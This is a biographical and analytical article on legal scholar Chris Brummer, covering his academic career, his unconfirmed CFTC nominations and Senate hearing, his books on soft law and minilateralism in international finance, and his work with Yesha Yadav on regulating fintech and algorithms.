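# Chris Brummer: career, books and work on financial technology

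## Education, academic career and the nomination to the CFTC

Chris Brummer is an American legal scholar and the Agnes Williams Sesquicentennial Professor of Financial Technology at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, DC. He writes about how countries coordinate their financial rules and how regulators should treat fintech, or financial services built on new technology. Examples include automated investment advice, online lending and cryptoassets (digital tokens on a ledger that many computers share). President Barack Obama nominated him in 2016, and again in January 2017, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates derivatives markets, but he never took a seat.

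A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil or an interest rate. A farmer who sells wheat futures in spring locks in a price for the coming harvest, and the buyer gains if the price of wheat rises. In a swap, another kind of derivative, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for one that moves with the market. The CFTC had long overseen futures. In 2010 Congress also gave it most of the swaps market through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, and much of what senators later asked Brummer about stemmed from these added responsibilities.

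### Training and academic posts

Brummer has a bachelor's degree from Washington University in St. Louis, a law degree from Columbia and a doctorate from the University of Chicago. Neither his Georgetown Law faculty profile nor the White House gives the doctorate's field. The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2016) has the fullest account of the dates of his early career. He was an associate at the corporate law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore from 2004 to 2006, then an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University Law School until 2009.

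Brummer spent much of 2008 on loan from Vanderbilt to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock and bond markets. He was an academic fellow in its Office of International Affairs, which dealt with foreign regulators, during the financial crisis. He later told senators that the experience had taught him how much depends on international coordination, and that his work had since focused on the cross-border oversight of securities and derivatives.

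Georgetown hired him with tenure in 2009, according to *Chris Brummer*, a biography from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. He then held visiting posts at Basel in 2010, at Heidelberg and the University of California's Hastings law school in 2011, at the London School of Economics in 2012 and at the University of Pennsylvania in 2015. He also held fellowships at two think tanks, the Milken Institute from 2011 and the Atlantic Council from 2012. Singapore Management University named him its Jones Day Professor in Commercial Law in 2022, and in 2023 he gave the Chorley lecture for the *Modern Law Review* at the London School of Economics. His chair at Georgetown, which in 2017 was the Agnes N. Williams Research Professorship, now has financial technology in its title.

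From 2009 he was also faculty director of the law school's Institute of International Economic Law. International economic law covers the rules on trade, investment, tax, finance and government debt. According to Georgetown Law's *The Institute*, the institute offers courses, supports research and holds meetings between officials, companies and academics. John Jackson founded it in 1999 as a centre for trade law. In his director's message in the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Brummer wrote that it had expanded into tax, monetary affairs and financial regulation, and he named financial technology, data and automation among the subjects of its next phase.

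Judging by that year's programme, the director's job was largely to bring people together at events. In October 2016 Brummer moderated a discussion of Brexit with the French, German, Slovak and EU ambassadors, which C-SPAN broadcast live. On 2 December Thomas Curry, the Comptroller of the Currency (the federal regulator of national banks), used an institute event to announce that his office would consider granting national bank charters to fintech companies. This mattered to the industry because such a charter would let a company work across the country under one federal regulator instead of collecting licences state by state. In June 2017 Brummer co-chaired the institute's annual conference on the World Trade Organization in Geneva with Joost Pauwelyn. The institute relied on outside support, and listed several law firms, GM Financial and the Comptroller's own office among its donors, partners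 and stakeholders. Such ties are common for a policy centre, but they are relevant when the same organisations appear at its events.

Brummer no longer runs the institute, though the date of his departure is uncertain. Georgetown Law's *MDIs after Silicon Valley Bank*, a page of institute news, lists him as faculty director in March 2022. An undated biography at ECGI, a corporate governance research network, also lists him as faculty director and mentions a speech he gave in 2023, so he probably held the post into that year. By April 2025, when Georgetown Law (2025) announced a new executive director, the institute had three faculty co-directors: Kathleen Claussen, Jennifer Hillman and Gregory Shaffer. The three cannot have shared the job before the summer of 2023, when Shaffer joined the law school (Georgetown Law, 2023). Brummer's directorship therefore most likely ended between early 2023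 and April 2025.

Brummer served for three years, until 2015, on the National Adjudicatory Council of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision. FINRA writes rules for brokers and brings disciplinary cases against those who break them. The council hears appeals from the panels that first decide these cases. It can uphold or overturn their findings and lower or raise penalties, up to a ban from the industry. It also rules on whether firms may employ people whose past offences would normally keep them out. A broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. CFTC commissioners also vote on enforcement cases, so the council gave Brummer some experience of a part of the job that professors seldom see.

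### The nomination of March 2016

Obama announced Brummer's nomination on 3 March 2016 and sent it to the Senate the same day. Brummer needed two nominations for the same seat because Mark Wetjen had resigned from the commission in 2015, before his term ended. The White House's *Presidential Nominations and Withdrawals Sent to the Senate* (2016) lists Brummer once for the remainder of Wetjen's term, to 19 June 2016, and once for the next full term, to 19 June 2021. The Atlantic Council noted that the five-member commission had been working with three members since Wetjen left.

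By law, no party can hold more than three of the CFTC's five seats, and presidents often nominate a Democrat and a Republican together. Brummer, a Democrat, was paired with Brian Quintenz, a Republican who ran a small investment fund registered with the CFTC and had earlier advised an Ohio congresswoman. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, had recommended Quintenz.

CFTC nominees go before the Senate Agriculture Committee because futures trading in the United States developed around farm goods. The committee did not hear the two men until 15 September. By then the first of Brummer's two terms had expired.

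### What the two nominees told the senators

The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Nominations of Christopher James Brummer and Brian D. Quintenz to Be Commissioners* (2018) is the transcript of the 78-minute hearing. Nominees at such hearings try to commit themselves to as little as possible. Both men promised to visit farms and supported sound markets, and their answers to many questions were nearly interchangeable. They differed mostly in which concerns they put first.

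Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, began by complaining, as did several colleagues, that farmers and ranchers had not caused the 2008 crisis but were now paying for the rules that followed. He asked whether the CFTC had properly weighed costs against risks. Quintenz cited a record-keeping rule that would have required farmers and ranchers to keep searchable copies even of text messages that might lead to a trade. He said the agency had fixed it, but only after years. Brummer agreed that the law requires the CFTC to consider costs and that rules should rest on data, but added that the cost of another financial crisis should also be weighed. Agri-Pulse's *CFTC nominees pledge to seek farm input* (2016) also reported that Brummer had stressed that policing the futures market badly could endanger the whole economy.

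Brummer and Quintenz came closest to a plain disagreement over the threshold for swap dealers. A firm whose swap dealing exceeds a certain yearly volume must register with the CFTC and meet requirements on capital, conduct towards customers, reporting and record keeping. The threshold was $8 billion and was due to fall to $3 billion, which would have required many more firms to register. Timothy Massad, then the agency's chairman, had just recommended delaying the drop by a year. Brummer accepted that the agency should get the rule right, but said that any delay "should be a purposeful one." CFTC data had made him fear that deals in swaps on physical commodities were escaping notice. Quintenz feared that if the threshold caught too many firms, some would stop offering swaps, and the business and its risk would be concentrated in the few that stayed.

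FIA (2017), the futures industry's trade association, reported a further objection that Quintenz made at a second hearing in July 2017. The threshold counts notional value, the sum used to calculate a swap's payments, and he considered that a poor measure of risk. The objection has merit, because two firms that swap interest payments on $100 million do not normally exchange the $100 million. If the two rates differ by one percentage point over a year, $1 million changes hands. This supports using a better measure, but it does not address Brummer's worry about unseen dealing.

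The two were closer on position limits, which cap the number of contracts that one trader may hold in a commodity so that nobody can corner the market or push the price around. The CFTC's *Position Limits Reproposal Supporting Statement for OMB Collection No. 3038-0013* (2016), written three months after the hearing, describes the aim as preventing excessive speculation and manipulation while keeping enough trading for genuine hedgers. A grain merchant who has bought a million bushels from farmers may want to sell futures on about as many to protect himself if the price falls, and a blunt cap would stop him. The rules therefore exempt a "bona fide hedge", and the long dispute has been over which trades qualify.

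Joe Donnelly, an Indiana Democrat, asked both nominees whether they would help to finish a strong rule in good time. "Absolutely," said Brummer, who wanted a sensible hedging exemption but no loopholes for their own sake. He also told Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that he would work with firms that trade physical commodities so that the exemptions allowed for their normal practices. Quintenz also committed to help, but with more conditions. He said the CFTC had proposed such rules four times, and a federal court had thrown out the only one it completed. He thought the problem was the agency's perspective rather than its effort, because the current proposal limited well-tried hedging practices and made firms seek the commission's approval for them.

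Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about clearing houses. A clearing house steps between the two sides of a trade and owes each of them what the other had promised, so that if one side goes bankrupt the other still gets its money. It collects deposits from its members to cover this. Dodd-Frank pushed standard swaps into clearing houses because in 2008 nobody could tell who owed what to whom. As a result, a great deal of risk now sits in a few institutions. Brummer wanted regulators to inspect the clearing houses, check their capital and risk procedures, look at what members contribute, and keep taxpayers from ever paying for a failure. Quintenz also wanted the clearing houses to meet their obligations, and to be able to survive the failure of their two largest members. His answer was more complete because it also addressed what happens if a clearing house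 fails anyway. He wanted a procedure for that to be established and known to the market beforehand, so that a failure would not start a panic.

Stabenow also asked about cybersecurity. The CFTC had tightened its rules on protecting trading systems the week before, and she wondered whether a standard of "best practices" was enough or whether government and industry needed a more specific and closely coordinated approach. Neither man took up the idea of a more specific approach. Quintenz preferred to let firms with large security budgets spend them as they saw fit, so long as they met a high standard. Brummer called best practices a start and wanted the agency to check that firms met the benchmarks and to send its own staff into the field.

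Brummer and Quintenz differed more clearly on funding. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York said the agency had about 750 staff and a $250 million budget to oversee markets of about $300 trillion, $270 trillion of it in swaps. (That is also notional value, so it overstates the money at stake, but the staff had to watch all of it.) When Sherrod Brown of Ohio asked whether the agency had enough to deal with cyberattacks, Brummer said that funding had not kept up with the agency's responsibilities and that he had serious concerns about whether it was sufficient. Quintenz said he could not judge until he was at the agency. Donnelly asked whether the CFTC could pay for itself, and both promised him a written reply. Roberts closed the hearing by saying there would be neither user fees nor extra funding.

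The senators also asked Brummer about cross-border rules, access to the source code of trading algorithms, and a passage in one of his articles on whether unelected regulators are legitimate.

### Two nominations, no vote

On 28 September the Senate Agriculture Committee approved both men by voice vote, with seventeen senators attending and none voting nay. The committee's *Business Meeting on Pending Nominations* (2016) records that the meeting opened and closed at 12:22 p.m.

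The full Senate then took no action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Return of Nominations to the President Under Senate Rule XXXI*, the rule allows the Senate to act on a nomination only during the session in which it arrives, unless the Senate waives the rule. The session ended on 3 January 2017. That day's Congressional Record (2017) lists both of Brummer's nominations among those returned to the President without action, with Quintenz's directly below them.

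Obama renominated Brummer on 17 January, three days before leaving office. The short term had long expired, so the White House's *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate* lists Brummer only for the term ending in June 2021. On 28 February President Donald Trump withdrew the nomination, along with Obama's new nomination of Quintenz. Greene (2017) reported the withdrawal the next day in *Trump Pulls CFTC Nominations For 2 Obama Picks*, and the primary record is the President's message in the Congressional Record (2017) for 28 February. The message withdrew 23 nominations, all but one of them Obama's. The new administration was withdrawing its predecessor's nominations in bulk, and there is no sign in these records of an objection to Brummer himself.

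The next nominations did depend on party. Trump renominated Quintenz alongside Rostin Behnam, a Democrat who had spent six years as an aide to Stabenow on the Agriculture Committee. The Senate confirmed both unanimously on 3 August 2017, according to the CFTC's *U.S. Senate Unanimously Confirms Giancarlo as Chairman, Quintenz and Behnam as Commissioners* (2017). Quintenz took the Republican seat for which Obama had first nominated him. Trump nominated him to chair the agency in February 2025, but that nomination was withdrawn in September, as Foley & Lardner noted. Behnam took his oath on 6 September 2017 for a term expiring in June 2021 (CFTC, 2017), the same term for which Obama had twice nominated Brummer.

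## How countries agree on financial rules without treaties

Brummer's first book, *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (Cambridge University Press, 2012; revised edition, 2015), is about the international coordination he watched from the SEC in 2008. He had worked out the book's theory in an earlier article, "How International Financial Law Works (and How It Doesn't)". Both are about why regulators from many countries agree on standards that nobody has a legal duty to follow, and why many of them then follow those standards, sometimes at a cost to their own banks.

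Soft law is the usual name for agreed standards that are not legally binding. It also includes reports on best practice and memorandums in which regulators promise to help each other. A country that breaks a treaty, by contrast, commits a legal wrong against the other parties. If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shuts out another member's steel in breach of its commitments, the injured country can bring a case and may win the right to raise tariffs in return. Domestic rules bind firms, and a regulator can fine a bank that breaks them. An international standard on bank capital has no legal force until a national authority adopts it as a rule, and a country that never adopts it breaks no law.

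In *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance--and not Trade*, Brummer (2010) called it perplexing that international finance relies on soft law while trade relies on treaties and formal organisations. The usual explanation, which Verdier (2013) attributes to Brummer among others in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, is that soft law offers speed, flexibility and expertise. Regulators can agree on a technical standard without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and can change it when markets change. Tariff cuts need less revision, and a country that opens its market wants a firm promise in return.

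The planners who met at Bretton Woods in 1944 to design the postwar economic order expected little capital to cross borders, so they created institutions for money and trade but none to regulate private finance. When that system broke down in the 1970s, national regulators faced new cross-border problems but had no authority to sign treaties, so they formed clubs instead. Brummer adds in his second book that the United States had little need to push for more, because anyone who wanted capital had to come to its markets.

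### Why states might keep promises that do not bind them

The argument starts from the fact that money crosses borders easily while a regulator's authority mostly stops at them. A bank that dislikes New York's collateral rules may be able to book the same trade in London. Moving business to the place or legal form with the weakest rules is called regulatory arbitrage. The stricter country loses the business and may still suffer if the bank fails. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Financial Law* (2015), a chapter of the revised book, Brummer argues that common standards sharply reduce opportunities for regulatory arbitrage and help regulators share information.

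Brummer argues that financial standards have winners and losers. A capital rule may cost one country's banks far more than another's, which gives the losers a reason to agree to it and then quietly cheat. Many legal theorists had instead treated financial standards as a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. In that case, nobody gains by deviating once everyone has chosen, so the agreement needs no enforcement. In the abstract of his article, which International Law Reporter posted in 2010, Brummer also faults political scientists for the opposite mistake, treating law as a mere product of power.

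Brummer suggests that reputation, markets and institutions can hold an agreement together even when the countries that lose from it can cheat and nobody can sue them.

Reputation matters because regulators deal with each other repeatedly, and one that has often broken its word will find it harder to gather allies later. The best example is the 2002 memorandum on sharing information among members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the international body of stock-market regulators. An agency pursuing an insider trader often needs bank or telephone records from abroad, so an agency that refuses such requests may later need the same help itself. The organisation also screened applicants before they signed, to make sure they had the legal power to help. Verdier, one of Brummer's critics, counts the memorandum among the system's successes.

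Market pressure comes from investors and lenders. If they believe that countries that follow the standards have safer banks, they should offer those banks cheaper funding, while countries that ignore the standards should face higher funding costs. Institutional pressure comes partly from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which assess countries' rules and lend to governments that need loans. It also comes from the Financial Stability Board, which the G-20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to coordinate reform and monitor its adoption.

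Brummer writes in the chapter that "under certain circumstances" these pressures make soft law more coercive than traditional theories predict, but he says in the article that structural flaws weaken them. He dismisses a global financial regulator as impractical and instead proposes more transparency, so that national authorities bear more of the consequences of their own decisions.

### A capital standard on its way from Basel to a bank

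The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Switzerland, agreed on its first capital accord in 1988. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the accord, banks were to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted at half and needed $4. The officials who agreed to the accord could commit only to putting it into their own countries' rules.

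Many did, which makes the accord the standard example of soft law that worked. But Verdier cites the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, who argue that the United States and Britain forced the accord on Japan to protect their own banks from Japanese competition. If they are right, the accord is better evidence that power makes soft law work than that reputation does. Verdier also thinks the accord weakened substantially over time.

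Its successor, Basel II, which the committee finished in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of risk. If a bank's model halves the estimated risk of that company loan, the bank needs $4 of capital instead of $8. A lenient supervisor can approve a generous model without departing from the text, a failure that is hard to see from outside. Countries can also fail in cruder ways, by adopting a standard late, adopting only the parts they like, or adopting all of it and not enforcing it. The United States, a leading member of the committee, had still not fully implemented Basel II in 2013.

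Monitoring is supposed to catch these failures. After the 2008 crisis the committee wrote a third accord, Basel III, and began to grade its members' rules and publish the results. In December 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the third of four grades. The EU got its worst mark for derivatives, where it exempted banks from holding capital against one risk in their trades with many companies and governments. Public shaming failed to change this exemption, which the EU kept when it rewrote its capital rules in 2024.

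The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, is a more recent test. The committee wanted it in force by 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed its own start to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the United States, where regulators had published a draft in July 2023 but not finished it. That June the European Commission postponed the part on trading risk to the same date, also out of concern about EU banks' ability to compete.

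Brummer's theory predicts some of this. In the chapter, he quotes the argument that a regulator who doubts that others will keep their word "has no incentive to take action itself." The British and the Europeans also postponed the standard rather than renouncing it, so it still had some influence. But reputation was supposed to overcome this kind of doubt, and it did not do so on time.

### What the critics say

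Verdier's strongest objection is that investors may reward banks and countries that get around capital rules, because the rules make banks safer partly by making them less profitable. If the $100 loan earns $1 after costs, shareholders who put up $8 get a 12.5% return, while those who put up $4 get 25%. Brummer could reply that a bank's lenders, unlike its shareholders, should prefer a thicker capital cushion. That reply is fair for lenders who expect to lose money if the bank fails, but much weaker for those who expect a government rescue, as many did before 2008.

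Verdier also draws on Andrew Walter's study of East Asian governments after the financial crisis of 1997. Foreign investors and the IMF wanted them to adopt international standards, while powerful banks and conglomerates at home resisted. The governments responded with what Walter calls "mock compliance," adopting the standards on paper but ignoring them in practice. This worked because outsiders could check a country's laws more easily than they could check what its supervisors did. Brummer's call for transparency targets roughly this problem, but a country that wants to hide its noncompliance has some control over what it discloses.

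Verdier finds that soft law's results are also uneven. It has helped regulators assist each other and has removed differences that hinder cross-border business. It has done poorly at raising standards where domestic resistance is strong, at keeping capital requirements high, and at winding up international banks, where each country tends to seize the assets within its reach for its own creditors. He concludes that cooperation usually succeeds when regulators, the financial industry or the great powers strongly want it and the others tolerate it. On this view, soft law survives largely because it came first and suits those three groups, so its survival doesn't prove that it works best.

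I think the unevenness is the hardest point for Brummer to answer. His theory fits the memorandum on sharing information, where every country gains by complying, but he built it to explain cases where some countries lose.

Bill Bratton, reviewing the book for Jotwell in 2012, doubted the argument from reputation for a different reason. American companies had spent decades building a reputation for keeping unwritten promises to workers and creditors, but in the 1980s their managers quickly gave it up when the costs changed. Bratton accepted that reputation constrains regulators to some extent, and thought the book did not overstate its case. He also noted that the book has little on countries competing to offer weaker rules, though preventing such competition is much of the reason for having common standards.

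Other scholars dispute the category of soft law. Turk (2014), in *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis*, explains the system through the behavior of rational, interdependent states rather than through soft law and networks of regulators. Jordan, in *How international finance really works*, argues that lawyers from different legal traditions understand the same standards differently, which makes "soft law" a questionable label for all of them. David Zaring's view is closer to Brummer's but goes further. In an abstract that International Law Reporter (2016) posted, he calls it disingenuous of regulators to deny that their rules are binding law, because the rules work much as traditional international law does.

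### Minilateralism and the countries left out

Brummer's second book, *Minilateralism* (2014), extends the argument from finance to trade and money. In its introduction, "Rethinking Cooperation in a Multipolar World", he observes that countries had reached no major global trade agreement since 123 of them created the WTO more than fifteen years earlier. He blames the cost of running very large institutions and the relative decline of the United States, which had once been strong enough to push such agreements through.

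*Confounding Ockham's Razor* (Chaffee, 2016), a long review of the book, sets out the three changes that Brummer describes. Governments look for the smallest group that can get a particular result, use informal agreements in place of treaties, and turn to financial engineering, which means pursuing diplomatic aims with market tools. For example, when China's central bank agrees to exchange its currency for another country's, firms in both countries can settle their trade without dollars. Brummer presents these changes mostly as an addition to global institutions, and only sometimes as a replacement.

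Small groups of countries still attract scholars because they act faster. Allen and Yuen (2026), in *Minilateralism*, also credit them with flexibility and a stronger sense of common purpose. The harm falls mostly on outsiders. Suppose country A charges a 10% tariff on shirts, which country C sells for $100 and country B for $105. With the tariff, C's shirts cost A's shops $110 and B's cost $115.50, so the shops buy from C. If A and B sign a trade deal that removes the tariff between them, B's shirts cost $105 and C loses the sale, although C is still the cheaper producer.

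Countries that had no part in writing international financial rules are still expected to follow them. Until 2009, nearly all the Basel Committee's members came from rich countries. Yet after the Asian crisis, the IMF and the World Bank began overseeing how developing countries carried out basic standards, most of which Verdier traces to committees of this kind.

Under what Brummer calls "smart minilateralism", officials should first decide what they want, then ask which tools are likely to achieve it, and finally ask whether the others affected will accept the result as a legitimate use of power. He suggests wider participation, popular votes on some initiatives, and courts that can rule on whether a body has exceeded its mandate. He also warns that too much participation in highly technical matters can threaten economic stability, because voters may know much less than the officials. His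 proposals would make decisions more accountable, but most would also slow down small groups, which are formed mainly to act quickly.

Chaffee accepts the thesis but doubts that the practice is new. Much of the economic diplomacy before the Second World War was done in small groups, and Brummer himself calls the postwar period of global institutions a "rare historical fluke." Chaffee also expects minilateralism to fail in some areas, such as the fight against bribery. The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977, and regional and selective treaties followed in the 1990s. Governments judged these insufficient and then agreed on a United Nations convention. Brummer can answer that he allows for small agreements that lead to larger ones. This is reasonable, though it makes the theory harder to refute, since it fits both coalitions that stay small and those that grow.

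### Defending the theory before the Senate

Brummer had to apply these ideas to a current dispute at his 2016 confirmation hearing for the CFTC. Regulators had agreed that the largest dealers should start posting collateral on 1 September that year for swaps that do not pass through a clearing house. The United States and Japan had gone ahead while most others delayed, according to the Senate Agriculture Committee's transcript.

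Brummer advised the United States to set high standards first and then seek partners. He told Sherrod Brown that it should find like-minded countries and build with them a market so large that others would be "either inspired or required" to adopt its rules. This advice summarizes minilateralism, including the pressure it puts on outsiders. He also thought the CFTC had already led some countries to speed up by standing firm.

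Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked whether it would make more sense to match the dates of America's main competitors. Brummer said he did not want to "reward bad behavior." Tillis answered that American banks were being "penalized for good behavior", and that a country that gained business by delaying would be tempted to delay again. Quintenz agreed with Tillis that everyone should move together. He had earlier asked how long other countries would take to follow if one went first, and how much business could move in the meantime.

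The EU began to apply its rules in February 2017, only five months after the Americans. That fits Brummer's view, though it does not prove that American firmness was the reason. The later delays to Basel III fit Tillis's view better. Going first seems to work when others follow soon and the leader's market is too big to avoid. Brummer's answer to Tillis did not allow for a leader that itself falls behind, but he did concede to Kirsten Gillibrand that some parts of the world might have no incentive to join the reforms.

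Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, raised the question of legitimacy by reading from one of Brummer's own articles. The article said that officials at agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve are not generally elected and are hard to remove, so their policymaking is "to some degree unaccountable to the public" and, some believe, illegitimate. Roberts asked Brummer why he wanted to become such a policymaker.

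The transcript dates the article to 2000, in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. The year is almost certainly wrong, since Brummer did not start work as a lawyer until 2004. Roberts probably meant "How International Financial Law Works", which Brummer's (2021) CV lists in that journal in 2011.

Brummer replied that complex markets need people with technical expertise, and that these experts need strong oversight from Congress. He said an unelected commissioner should be modest and work with elected lawmakers. His answer is consistent with his books. *Financial Reform's Internationalism* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) lends it some support, and argues that the way agencies carried out the Dodd-Frank reforms abroad shifted power over foreign affairs towards Congress.

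Congress can summon an American regulator who helped write a standard in Basel. But elsewhere, such standards often pass into national law without much parliamentary debate, as Völkerrechtsblog notes of Basel III. Lawmakers in a country with no seat on the Basel Committee cannot question anyone who took part in the negotiations.

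## Regulating new financial technology and AI

At his 2016 hearing, Brummer told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the CFTC "should not be afraid to embrace new technologies" that make markets more efficient, but that it must protect taxpayers and ordinary users of those markets from the risks. In *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* (2018), Brummer and Vanderbilt law professor Yesha Yadav argue that regulators want clear rules, market integrity and innovation, but can have at most two of them at once. Regulators who pursue both innovation and market integrity therefore end up with complicated rules.

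### Why the goals conflict

Market integrity means that firms deal honestly with their customers and that one firm's failure does not cause others to fail. Innovation means new products and methods that help people raise money, spread risk or get cheaper services. Clear rules are easy to understand, predict and apply. Brummer and Yadav treat clarity as a goal in its own right, partly because complicated rules favour large firms. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, it takes 0.05% of annual revenue at a bank with revenue of $1 billion, but 25% at a startup with revenue of $2 million.

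A regulator that wants clear rules and market integrity has to ban whole classes of activity, which eliminates useful products along with harmful ones. If it wants clear rules and innovation, it has to keep the rules few and light, which leaves customers exposed. If it wants innovation and market integrity, it needs a complex set of rules and exemptions that small firms struggle to follow.

The evidence is the history of swaps regulation in the United States. In 2000 Congress freed most swaps between "sophisticated" parties from oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A group of senior regulators had asked for this, arguing that the market needed legal certainty and that early rules might not suit electronic trading as it developed. Swap dealers got clarity and room to innovate. In 2008 swaps on mortgage debt exposed Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG to ruinous losses. Congress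 then passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ran to 848 pages and led to nearly 22,000 pages of further rules.

Dodd-Frank fits the theory less neatly than the deregulation of 2000. By Brummer and Yadav's own account, Congress gave up clarity and also cared little for innovation, and Senator Elizabeth Warren campaigned on the idea that banking should be boring. Achieving one goal out of three is consistent with "at most two", but it does not show that innovation requires giving up clarity. A simpler explanation is that politicians loosen rules in good times and tighten them after a crash. Brummer and Yadav accept some of this, but reply that each swing is also a response to the trade-offs in the previous policy. Both explanations can be true, so the history illustrates the trilemma but does not prove it, and Brummer and Yadav themselves call it a hypothesis.

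### What data, AI and new firms change

Brummer and Yadav think regulators now know much less about what they are regulating than they used to. This is their main reason for disagreeing with the many analysts who see fintech as a continuation of earlier financial innovation.

Some of the uncertainty comes from data. Online lenders may look at a borrower's social media, shopping habits and the punctuation in text messages. This can open credit to people without a credit history, but it can also hurt them if an algorithm treats a thin record as a sign of risk and the lender charges them more. Much of the data is also unverified. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost billions of dollars in value. When trading programs act on such news before a person checks it, the error spreads in seconds.

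AI makes financial technology harder to regulate. Brummer and Yadav describe machine-learning algorithms as programs that "reprogram themselves over time" as they receive new data and feedback on their results. Regulators may be unable to predict what such a program will do, or to correct it while it is running. It may also fail in conditions its designers did not foresee or for which it has little data. Brummer and Yadav expected algorithms to take over whole chains of decisions at banks, from choosing borrowers to buying protection against default and investing the spare cash.

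They use the term AI loosely, though. One of their examples is the smart contract, a blockchain program that makes a payment when a set condition is met. Most smart contracts follow fixed instructions and don't learn from data.

Brummer and Yadav's main example of automated investment advice is Betterment, a "robo-adviser" whose software allocates clients' savings according to their circumstances and appetite for risk. Betterment managed $4.8 billion in June 2016, when Britain voted to leave the EU and markets fell sharply. It temporarily halted trading to spare clients the high costs of dealing in a volatile market. Regulators were concerned about how well it had warned clients that it might do this. Brummer and Yadav also take the episode as a sign that algorithms perform badly in turbulent markets. This inference is weak, since a firm with human advisers could have made the same decision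 for the same reason.

The argument about new firms is stronger. A startup may supply only one piece of a loan, such as an app that collects data from the borrower's phone, while other companies score the borrower and lend the money. No single company then has much reason to check the whole process. Small firms are also less able to survive their own mistakes, so they often need strict rules most but can least afford to comply with them.

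### Source code and subpoenas

Brummer had already faced a question about access to algorithms at his confirmation hearing. The CFTC wanted access to the source code of automated trading systems without a subpoena. Thom Tillis told the nominees that he could find no evidence that the existing subpoena requirement wasn't working, and that the proposal seemed like a "power grab."

Brian Quintenz agreed, according to the Senate Agriculture Committee's transcript. He said that source code reveals a firm's future strategy as well as its past trades, and that the agency could take many other steps before it needed to compel disclosure. Brummer was less definite. He said that due process had been essential to the rule of law since Roman times and that the CFTC must have rules to protect the information it collects. But he had heard of concerns about surveillance, and wanted to ask the staff responsible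 for enforcement and financial stability whether they had the tools they needed. He promised due process and confidentiality whatever the agency decided.

This left open whether he would keep the subpoena requirement. Tillis had asked him for a position, but his caution was reasonable because he had not yet seen how the agency used its powers. Source code would also have given the CFTC only part of the information it needed about a machine-learning system, whose behaviour depends on its training data too.

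### An adviser that keeps learning

Suppose a regulator approves an automated adviser that puts 30% of a typical client's savings into technology shares. The model keeps learning after approval, and after technology shares rise for two years, it recommends 60%. A client with $20,000 now has $12,000 in these shares instead of $6,000, so a 40% fall would cost the client $4,800 instead of $2,400.

Under a strict, clear rule, the company may not change the model without new approval. Clients keep the portfolio that the regulator examined, and everyone knows what the law requires. But the company also needs approval to correct the model's mistakes, such as a tendency to misjudge how soon clients will need their money.

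A clear, permissive rule might let the company change the model freely as long as it tells clients that an algorithm manages their savings. In that case, the model improves quickly, but it also drifts to 60% without anyone at the regulator noticing.

With case-by-case judgement, the regulator lets the model learn, asks for regular reports and steps in when the advice moves too far from what the regulator approved. This could catch the drift and keep the improvements. However, the company cannot know in advance how much change the regulator will allow, and a rival with better lawyers may be treated more leniently.

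The regulator could instead limit only the result, for example by allowing no more than 40% of a client's savings in any one industry. This rule is simple, lets the model keep learning and prevents most of the extra loss. It works because the regulator knew which risk to limit, and it would not stop the model from moving all its clients out of the same bonds on the same day.

### Guidance, pilots, licences and sandboxes

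Regulators rarely use any of these approaches in pure form. Brummer and Yadav assess several tools that ease the trade-off, starting with informal guidance. In a no-action letter, SEC staff tell a firm that they would not recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. Such letters are quick, but they protect only the firm that asked and guarantee nothing. The agency also learns little from guidance, since firms don't have to report back. The SEC also issued guidance explaining that robo-advisers owe clients the same duty of loyalty and care as other advisers and should tell clients about the algorithm's role.

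Guidance has worked less well for initial coin offerings, in which a startup raises money by selling digital tokens. The SEC said that whether tokens were securities would depend on the facts of each offering, so sellers had no clear-cut rule. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 test, tokens are securities if buyers invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The same token may meet that test when people buy it hoping that its developers will drive up the price, but not when they buy it to pay for online storage.

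Brummer edited *Cryptoassets* (2019), a collection of essays on this new field, and co-wrote its chapter on what sellers of tokens should disclose. He had also told a House committee that such offerings needed clear and tailored disclosure rules. His *Fintech Law in a Nutshell* (2020), part of a series of short guides for law students, introduces the subject.

Pilot programs produce better information than guidance does. In October 2016 the SEC began a two-year pilot on the smallest step by which share prices can move, using 1,400 smaller companies. Some shares kept the usual step of one cent, while others moved to five cents, so the agency could compare how well they traded. But a firm in a pilot cannot be sure the law will still permit its product when the pilot ends.

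Licences are a longer-lasting way to regulate new financial technology. Congress, for example, let startups raise up to about $1 million a year from the public online, with limited disclosure and a cap on what each person could invest. The rules are clear, but Brummer and Yadav cite the law professor Usha Rodrigues, who doubted that good companies would use them. Strong startups can raise money privately from rich investors, which may leave the public with the weak ones.

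At Brummer's institute in 2016, Thomas Curry announced a national charter for fintech companies. The Comptroller's office planned to judge each applicant on its own facts, and critics complained that it had not explained how it would evaluate or supervise them. State regulators sued to stop the charter, and as of September 2018 no company had taken it up.

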